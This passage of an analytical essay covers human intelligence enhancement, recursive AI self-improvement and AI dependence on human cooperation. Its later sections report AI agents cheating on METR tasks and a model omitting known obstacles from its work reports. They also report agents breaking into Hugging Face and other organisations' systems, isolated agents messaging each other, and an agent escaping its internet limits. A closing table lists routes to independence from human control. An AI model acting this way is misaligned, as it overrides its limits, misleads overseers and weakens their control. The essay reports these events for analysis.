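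He assumes that unaligned AGI would kill everyone, so any research that brings AGI closer does harm. He also assumes that enhancement would be open to everybody, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and unfair. This makes the test stricter, since he can't rely on the carefully chosen team that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Which research speeds up more

Enhancement would probably speed up both AI capability research and alignment research, so the dispute is about which would gain more. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who use the term *differential intellectual progress* for the aim of having AI safety work outpace AI capability work.

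A rough model shows why the difference matters. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower the figure by about one percentage point. He called both numbers very uncertain. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise take 20 years and, for simplicity, that enhanced researchers start work at once:

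| Speed of alignment research | Speed of capability research | Years until superintelligence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 20 | 30% |
| Doubled | Doubled | 10 | 30% |
| Tripled | Doubled | 10 | 20% |
| 1.5 times | Doubled | 10 | 35% |

If alignment research goes *a* times faster and capability research *c* times faster, the remaining risk is 50 − 20 × *a*/*c* per cent. The risk depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, so doubling both leaves it unchanged but brings it ten years closer. Benson-Tilsen argues the same without numbers: if alignment research is on course to finish after capability research, speeding up both equally won't make it finish first.

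Equal gains would do harm if other protections still took as long as before. A treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate would be ready in time in the first row of the table but five years late in the second.

### Where enhanced people would work

Money is the simplest reason to expect enhanced people to join AI companies. Capability research pays well, carries status and gives quick results, whereas society seldom rewards work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that very intelligent people may especially like ambitious technical problems they can work on alone at a computer. In recent years people have kept entering the field even as warnings about it became common, and enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and be offered the same salaries. AI companies could also recruit them directly, with more money to spend on it than most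 other employers.

The first families to use enhancement might make this worse. Benson-Tilsen suspects that parents who ignore the reasons for caution would tend to be overconfident, keen on technology and hostile to regulation, and that their children might share these traits. If those children formed a close community, they might all make the same mistakes, and society might trust their judgement too much.

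He had already answered part of this in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that if society steers its cleverest people into building dangerous AI, that is already a problem, and fixing it may take more intelligence. He also speculates that bullying and isolation push some gifted children towards AI, and that with more peers they might do science together "rather than trying to build a scientist". He doesn't know how common this is, and says it could be 4 per cent or 40. Having more peers might help from childhood, but enhanced people could take jobs at AI companies as soon as they graduated, long before they had reformed society.

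### Whether alignment can use the extra brainpower

Even if enhanced people split equally between capability and alignment research, alignment might benefit less. Capability researchers can see where current systems fail, try a fix and measure the result. Benson-Tilsen thinks most of the important alignment problems show up only in AGI, so alignment researchers have nothing to run the crucial experiments on. Capability ideas also combine more easily. A new training method may work with many model designs and data sets, whereas progress in alignment often means learning that some type of solution can't work.

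This makes alignment harder to divide among many people. Benson-Tilsen compares it to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science for which mathematicians have proved that whole families of strategies must fail. Newcomers who haven't learned these results will probably waste their time on one of those strategies. Extra researchers might therefore help capabilities more than alignment, because capability researchers could run many useful experiments at once, while new alignment researchers might mostly repeat one another's failures.

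He concludes that alignment gains mainly from having more extremely intelligent people, while capability research also gains from large numbers of fairly intelligent ones. This seems to imply that a small, widespread improvement would be the most dangerous kind, but even a small improvement would increase the number of extremely intelligent people by the largest proportion. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, the number of people above 130 would rise about sevenfold and the number above 160 about 43-fold, assuming a normal curve.

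McAleese draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that extra intelligence may help most where people can't rely on trial and error. Benson-Tilsen also gave this reason in his case for enhancement. The disagreement is over how much extra intelligence helps researchers with a problem that gives them little feedback. Both views could be right at different levels of ability, if researchers make almost no progress below some level and rapid progress above it. Nobody knows where that level would be, or whether enhancement could reach it.

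McAleese also suggests that people could act now by turning alignment problems into concrete tests and breaking them into parts, so that many moderately talented researchers could make progress by trial and error. But the problems that worry Benson-Tilsen most are ones that nobody yet knows how to test.

### Research that a halt would miss

Benson-Tilsen places capability research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research uses large, expensive training runs to scale up ideas that already work. Blue research looks for new theoretical ideas. He thinks that Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

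Enhancement would probably help theorists more than large-scale projects, because theorists mainly lack difficult ideas, while large-scale projects also need chips, electricity and money. Theorists often work in small, separate groups, and a few new ideas might let them work together. Large-scale research could still gain indirectly, since each success attracts more investors and staff.

Theoretical research is also harder to regulate. Inspectors can detect a large data centre by its chips, power supply and heat, but a theorist needs only an ordinary computer and people to talk to. This is a serious problem for the plan to halt AI development first and enhance people afterwards, because a halt that covered only large training runs would leave enhanced theorists free to look for ways to build AGI with less computing power. The longer the halt lasted, the smaller the data centre someone might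 need to break it. Theorists would still have to test their ideas, so limits on computing would slow them down, but those limits would matter less as the ideas improved.

### Why regulation might fall behind

Regulators might gain the least from human enhancement. Explaining the danger of AI takes a lot of work but doesn't require brilliant new ideas. Politicians need time to absorb the message and negotiate, and they have other things to worry about. Most of the people involved are already alive and would gain little from enhancement, especially if the best methods work only before birth. Lobbyists with a financial interest in AI would also oppose the regulators.

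Control could fail suddenly rather than weaken gradually. Benson-Tilsen compares AI regulation to efforts to stop tax evasion and media piracy, where a small advantage can be enough for evaders to defeat enforcement.

Enhanced people could also be hard to supervise as individuals. Society's methods of teaching values and spotting lies or overconfidence developed among people of ordinary ability. Opponents of enhancement can use this point to answer the reversal test, in which they have to explain why the present level of intelligence should happen to be the safest. Institutions have adapted to that level, so a rapid change could disrupt them. This answer is weaker against gradual enhancement, which would give institutions time to adapt again.

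A race between states could raise the risk from AI before any enhanced person starts work. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a government might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival was enhancing its people and not sharing the technology. Copying the rival would mean waiting about two decades for children to grow up, so AI would look like the quicker way to avoid being overtaken. AI companies might hurry too, for fear that enhanced people would replace them or shut them down. Governments that quarrelled over enhancement would find it harder to agree on limits to AI. Sharing the technology would weaken the motive to race, but it would give every country more people able to build AGI.

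### Intelligence without wisdom

More intelligence could be dangerous if wisdom didn't grow with it. Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case little harm would follow.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a related argument about science in general. As Fenton (2010) explains in *The perils of failing to enhance*, they considered cognitive enhancement by genetic engineering or drugs a serious threat because it would speed up science, and a morally corrupt minority could misuse the results. They concluded that humanity urgently needs to improve its morals first, Gordon and Ragonese report in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. John Harris objected that putting moral improvement first could delay life-saving discoveries,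 and Gordon and Ragonese add that it would also hold back moral enhancement. In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow objects to moral enhancement because it would give some people power over others, and he expects people to use the technology more for ill than for good.

Even without a corrupt minority, well-meaning people who misjudge the danger could cause an AI disaster, so strategic judgement matters as well as kindness. A reader who commented on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that intelligence brings such judgement. By a simple estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, though corrections in the discussion reduced this to roughly six or seven million. Almost none of them work on AI risk. Ten years ago, the reason might have been that they had never thought about AI, but the reader considered that much less plausible now. On this view, enhancement would do little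 to improve humanity's poor strategic judgement and might leave humanity with harder problems to deal with.

The objection assumes that anyone with good judgement would work on AI risk. Some of those millions may have considered AI risk and disagreed that it matters so much, or decided that they could do more good in medicine. Still, their choices are some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's hope that very clever people would recognise the danger for themselves.

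Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic judgement is one of several rare abilities that humanity needs, along with solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people's views and organising large groups. He thinks these abilities require high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have the other traits could achieve much more with a higher IQ. Intelligence can also partly make up for missing traits, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to draw on. He therefore still sees great value in enhancement, but he also wants to develop the other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to improve the culture in which enhanced children would grow up.

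His answer explains how enhancement could produce more good strategists, but not why their number would grow faster than that of other brilliant people. Suppose one person in a thousand has the other traits, such as good judgement, regardless of IQ. About 250,000 people now score above 160, so about 250 of them would have those traits. If everyone gained 15 points, about 11 million people would score above 160, and 11,000 of them would have those traits. The number of people above 160 without them would have grown just as fast.

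Choosing genes for wisdom as well as intelligence might improve the proportion. But another reader pointed out that there is no equivalent of the IQ test for wisdom, and that collecting enough data with such a test would take too long. The same reader suggested that wisdom may at least be easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence.

### Consent, inequality and eugenics

Some critics would object to enhancement even if it made AI safer. One objection is that children can't consent to changes made before they are born. No child chooses her own genes, but a programme to produce alignment researchers would choose them partly for other people's benefit. BioEdge (2025) describes the ethicists Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder's principle of "procreative altruism", under which parents would also consider the rest of society when deciding which children to have. The article's examples are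 traits that place a heavy burden on others, such as psychopathy, but similar reasoning could favour children likely to help with AI. Douglas and Devolder oppose forcing anyone to have a particular kind of child, and they take seriously the risk that their principle could lead to coercion.

*The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* defends a "new eugenics" by arguing that it would be voluntary. But parents would make that choice for children who would later be expected to do the research, and pressure to do it might turn some of those children against the project.

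Another objection is that enhancement could increase inequality, because parents who could afford it might give their children a lasting advantage over others. Benson-Tilsen wants equal access but expects it only after the expensive early stages of development. The first enhanced people would therefore probably come from the most privileged families, and if AGI arrives soon, they will be the only enhanced people old enough to affect it. He also worries that people without enhancement might lose faith in their ability to influence the future, which would weaken public pressure to regulate AI.

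The history of eugenics is relevant because its supporters also claimed to be improving humanity's future. *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how a scientist as brilliant as Francis Galton could have devoted himself to eugenics. A reader of the blog recalls Galton's cheerful vision of healthy university men who earned certificates of fitness, married early and had at least three sons. Eugenics later inspired atrocities in Nazi Germany and abuses in the United States. The usual defence, which the post also presents, is that the evil was forced sterilisation and murder, and that voluntary improvement is different. But voluntary programmes are hardest to keep voluntary in an emergency. The argument for enhancement as a response to AI encourages people to believe that the alternative is extinction, and people who believe that may come to see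 coercion as a minor harm by comparison.

Other critics distrust effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Some of the interest in enhancement comes from this movement, and Benson-Tilsen has proposed enhancement as a new cause for it. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, criticised the effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill for giving an odd history of population ethics that left out its links with eugenics. Thorstad, the philosopher who argued against an intelligence explosion, has also written a series of posts on "human biodiversity". *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* (Evan_Gaensbauer, 2024) describes this as a modern version of race science that has attracted interest from prominent thinkers linked to effective altruism or the related rationality community. These criticisms give the public reason to ask who would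 choose the traits and why, and distrust of an enhancement programme could spread to its supporters' proposals for halting AI. However, they don't show that enhancement would fail to make AI safer.

### What would show that safety gains more

People already differ widely in ability, so researchers could look for evidence before anyone is enhanced. They could follow teenagers with exceptional results in mathematics and count how many later work on AI capability and how many on alignment. If the share choosing alignment rose with ability, say from 5 per cent of AI researchers at IQ 130 to 20 per cent at 160, that would be a reason to expect enhancement to favour safety. A flat or falling share would support the fear that enhanced people would mostly speed up AI.

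Researchers would also need to know how much more the most able people achieve in each field. Enhancement favours safety if extra ability multiplies alignment researchers' output more than capability researchers' output, as long as enhanced people don't disproportionately choose capability work. The effect on alignment research would be hard to measure because the field has few agreed standards of success, but experts could check which ideas still looked sound several years later. Enhanced people might also choose different careers from naturally gifted people, because they would have grown up with different parents and expectations. The most direct evidence would come when the first enhanced people chose their careers, which would be too late to reverse the decision to enhance them.

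## Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Enhanced people would have less time to make AI safe if AI were already speeding up its own development. Good and Chalmers expected this to happen eventually, while Thorstad expected it to be limited because new ideas get harder to find. Some of the people best placed to know now take the possibility seriously. In September 2026, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in writing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

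Rapid progress doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own research. AI can become more capable every year at a steady pace, and the pace can rise because companies spend more or find a better training method, even if AI did none of the research. If AI does raise the pace, the effect may level off. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next by enough to keep the process going without extra people or chips.

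### A model of research done by AI

Economists who study the question mostly start from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to get the same result. Let *L* be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With the same research effort, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>.

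The *returns parameter*, *r*, is λ/β. When λ is 1, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

As long as people do all the research, better software doesn't add researchers, and progress slows unless companies hire more. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

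| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 months | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.5 months | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the bottom row, infinitely many further doublings would follow in less than three weeks. That can't happen, so real software would reach some limit first, and that limit would determine how efficient it became.

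The transition could be abrupt even if *r* is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up from automating research as a separate parameter. Suppose that *r* is 0.7 but AI researchers work so fast at first that software efficiency doubles in a month. The first five doublings would then take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but regulators would still have little time to respond.

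### When chips hold up the research

The model so far has left out experiments. Researchers have to train AI systems to find out whether their ideas work, and this takes chips.

Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research effort, so that effort is proportional to the square root of each. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the chips available for experiments stay the same, research effort rises by only 41 per cent. This halves the effective value of *r*. If λ would otherwise be 1, a true *r* of 2 then means that every doubling takes the same time. With a true *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.89 times without the bottleneck. If thinking couldn't replace experiments at all, adding AI researchers would eventually stop increasing research effort.

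Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing. It also cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Companies evidently find experiments very useful, but they might need fewer if they could put far more thought into each one. Better software also reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, but this helps less if a new method has to be tested on models close to the largest size before anyone can trust it.

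AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100 but can't improve the other. The total falls by just under half, and any further progress on the first process would save almost nothing. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two.

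In reality the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Better AI also brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates put a lot of probability on values above 1, but the range is wide and extends below that threshold.

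A rough calculation shows why the answer is so uncertain. If growth has been fairly steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips a little faster. Suppose that research effort as a whole tripled every year. The published estimates of efficiency gains then imply the following:

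| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, pretraining only) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models, pretraining only) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (the whole development process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (the whole development process) | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. If effort only doubled each year, the middle row would give 1.6 instead of 1.0. The estimates therefore range from progress that quickly slows to progress that accelerates explosively, and the bottleneck from experiments could lower them all. Past values may also be a poor guide to the future, since *r* can fall as the easy improvements run out.

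AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running their own AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

### How quickly AI has become more capable

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It gives the tasks to an AI system and estimates how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

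GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of under four minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for that model, but lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its statistics. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's original estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. In METR's later data, the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158 days), which is roughly sevenfold growth a year.

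A long time horizon doesn't mean a system can work unsupervised for that long. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Systems also cheat, and METR's reviewers judged that at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

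METR now regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires plenty of tasks that the system fails, and the best systems can now complete most of METR's tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in March 2026, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. By October it still had no time horizons for newer leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The measure became least informative as AI was starting to do much of the work at AI companies.

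The research institute Epoch AI has a measure that works better for the most capable models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, so Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year.

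The speed-up in these figures came mostly in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted trends to four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and METR's time horizon. The best explanation was a shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI didn't help invent it. Epoch also couldn't establish a precise growth rate, because several curves fitted the data almost equally well.

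In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in coding, which raised the question again. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, thought AI's help with research was one possible reason. But in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he also pointed out that a single result can be a fluke and that Anthropic might have been catching up, since it had previously been behind on Epoch's index. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that Anthropic had made it much larger. A company can bring progress forward by spending more on one training run, but it can't keep increasing its spending at that rate.

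### What the companies report about their research

AI companies can see directly how much of their own work AI does, and Anthropic has published the most figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent said they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic warned that these figures probably overstate the real gain.

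Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose, as in a standard economic formula, that a researcher's output is proportional to code raised to the power of one-third. Eight times as much code would then double the output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several such models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him, and much of the gain disappears if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one.

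Surveys are even harder to interpret. In a risk report published in February, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the danger from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its broad questions and their framing, and METR's own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

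In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading a quarter of the projects doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress, since AI may take over the easier projects first.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range still needed human intervention. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that this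 is the first model rated "High" in that category that OpenAI has released to outside users. OpenAI also found that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a serious fault in a researcher, because someone else then has to discover the obstacles.

However, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no company had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They also found that no leading company systematically reports how much of its progress comes from AI-generated ideas.

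*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides similar evidence from a test on two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. This fits the companies' own figures, which are most impressive for code. The papers' own authors judged the agents' work, which avoided the weaknesses of two other methods. Automatic scores work only for narrow problems with checkable answers, and ordinary peer review is overloaded and partly random.

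### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on acceleration became public on 5 November 2026. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it held about 15 interviews with important staff and had access to data that companies normally keep secret, including test results for unreleased models and records of computing power and software efficiency. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's findings at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

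METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as under the earlier trend, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was more cautious. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

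METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If the estimates are right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict the much smaller company-wide figure. By Amdahl's law, making 46 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.7. Either the employees exaggerated or more than half of what limits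 Anthropic's progress is something AI doesn't yet speed up.

Earlier estimates were lower. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and at 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks, but the case for a full doubling depends on models that outsiders can't test.

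Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster", but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes him as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish has a stake in how people see the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR is more independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models.

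The measurement has weaknesses that better access wouldn't remove. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train AI most easily on those tasks, so the index may exaggerate the gain in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. And the experience of one company, Anthropic, doesn't show that the whole industry has sped up.

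METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of new ideas would stop further progress within twelve months. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more information came in, and it wasn't confident it was right. Future reports may be easier to check, because in October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

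### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, an explosion need not follow. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI software helps AI do research that leads to another *s* per cent. That leads to a further *s*<sup>2</sup> per cent, and so on. If *s* is below 1, the series adds up to 1/(1 − *s*). When people and chips continue to increase at a steady rate, the growth model gives the same multiple for the pace of progress in the long run:

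| Strength of the loop, *s* | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A loop at half the strength needed for an explosion would therefore double the pace permanently. The table also shows that a small error in *s* could matter a great deal when *s* is close to 1. Raising *s* from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit, whereas raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 makes hardly any difference.

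Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop. They calculated that each one-point rise in the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Since the introduction of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9 per cent, which gives *s* a value of 0.6. They concluded that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger, and they didn't rule out its crossing the threshold soon. Their result contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, since diminishing returns or a bottleneck can hold *s* below 1 even when AI does all the research.

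The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. At that rate, research would have become 3.6 times as productive over a year in which the index rose 15 points, while reaching the threshold would require it to become about eight times as productive. If the true gain that year was only 1.5-fold, each point added 2.7 per cent, and *s* would be about 0.2.

That would be close to the view of Ramez Naam, a futurist and technology writer. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to an *s* between 0.1 and 0.2. He also read OpenAI's chart of its models' results on real research tasks as flat. He expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with other technologies, and he admits that he may be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

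METR's later findings count against the lower end of Naam's range, because a loop that weak would speed up progress by only 11 per cent on its own. They don't refute him outright, for two reasons. First, more computing power also makes AI a better researcher, so AI could account for a large speed-up even if the feedback from its own software improvements was weak. Second, the table describes the long run, and a single year in which companies first hand over their coding to AI could be unusually fast. METR's central estimate fits a value of *s* around 0.5, which is close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure, though the two aren't fully independent because Tom Cunningham works at METR.

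Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities AI needs to improve software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Software improvements are easy to check, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. AI could improve rapidly at this and at mathematics, but much more slowly at work where success is harder to judge. That would limit the effects outside the laboratory, at least for a time, without stopping the loop.

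The evidence that AI is becoming more capable is strong, since it comes from several measures and doesn't depend on anything the companies keep secret. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is newer and comes mainly from one company's private data. AI has probably made Anthropic's progress substantially faster, perhaps twice as fast, but no one has shown that progress can keep accelerating without more people and chips. The clearest evidence would be progress that kept speeding up over several generations of models while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. Because a generation now lasts only months, that evidence could arrive within a year or two.

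## How long AI systems will need human cooperation

Even if AI systems did all the research on their successors, they would still run on chips that people made and electricity that people supplied. As long as that is true, people can in principle refuse to cooperate, however clever the systems become. Whether refusing would work depends on what the systems can do by themselves.

### Two kinds of independence

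An AI system that acts without human direction, choosing its own steps and perhaps its own aims, may still need human labour to keep running. A computer virus, for example, spreads through a network with nobody steering it, but it stops when people switch the machines off. A system could also survive without human labour and still follow human direction, as a fully automated chain of mines, factories and power stations would if it did whatever its owner told it to.

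In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted without direction. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot.

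These incidents are evidence only about whether agents can act without human direction. The agents still depended on computers that people owned and powered, and OpenAI could stop the September training run and pause other work with its most capable models. But people can stop an agent only if they notice what it is doing. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until a week later.

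### What AI systems need people for

| Need | What people do now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run and repair power stations and grids | Robots that can do this work, including outdoors and after storms |
| Chips | Mine quartz, make silicon wafers and keep chip factories working | AI that has learned the workers' unwritten knowledge or can rediscover it |
| Repair | Replace worn-out parts in data centres and in the machines that make the parts | Durable robots with good hands, which other robots can repair cheaply |
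| Construction | Build data centres, factories and power lines | Self-driving excavators and cranes, and robots that can do the wiring |
| Legal standing | Own the computers and sign the contracts | Laws that let AI systems own property, or people who sign for them |
| Money | Buy AI services and invest in AI companies | Income that the system controls, or an automated economy that supplies it without payment |
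| Permission to run | Decide whether to leave a system switched on | Copies beyond the developer's control, or so much reliance on the system that nobody dares to stop it |

The physical needs will probably last longest, because meeting them without people takes a great many robots. Legal standing and money could stop being obstacles much sooner, since one willing person can let an AI system use their name and bank account.

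In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (now at METR) proposed measuring such dependence by how far an industry's output would fall if all the people left. Farm output would still fall by 100 per cent, because tractors need people to operate them. She calls AI *adequate* in an industry once it can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left.

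Cotra thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they had to do AI research alone. She expects them to become adequate at it within a couple of years and to reach parity about two years later. Production, from chip factories to power stations, would follow once AI had enough robots to operate.

### Whether dependence protects people

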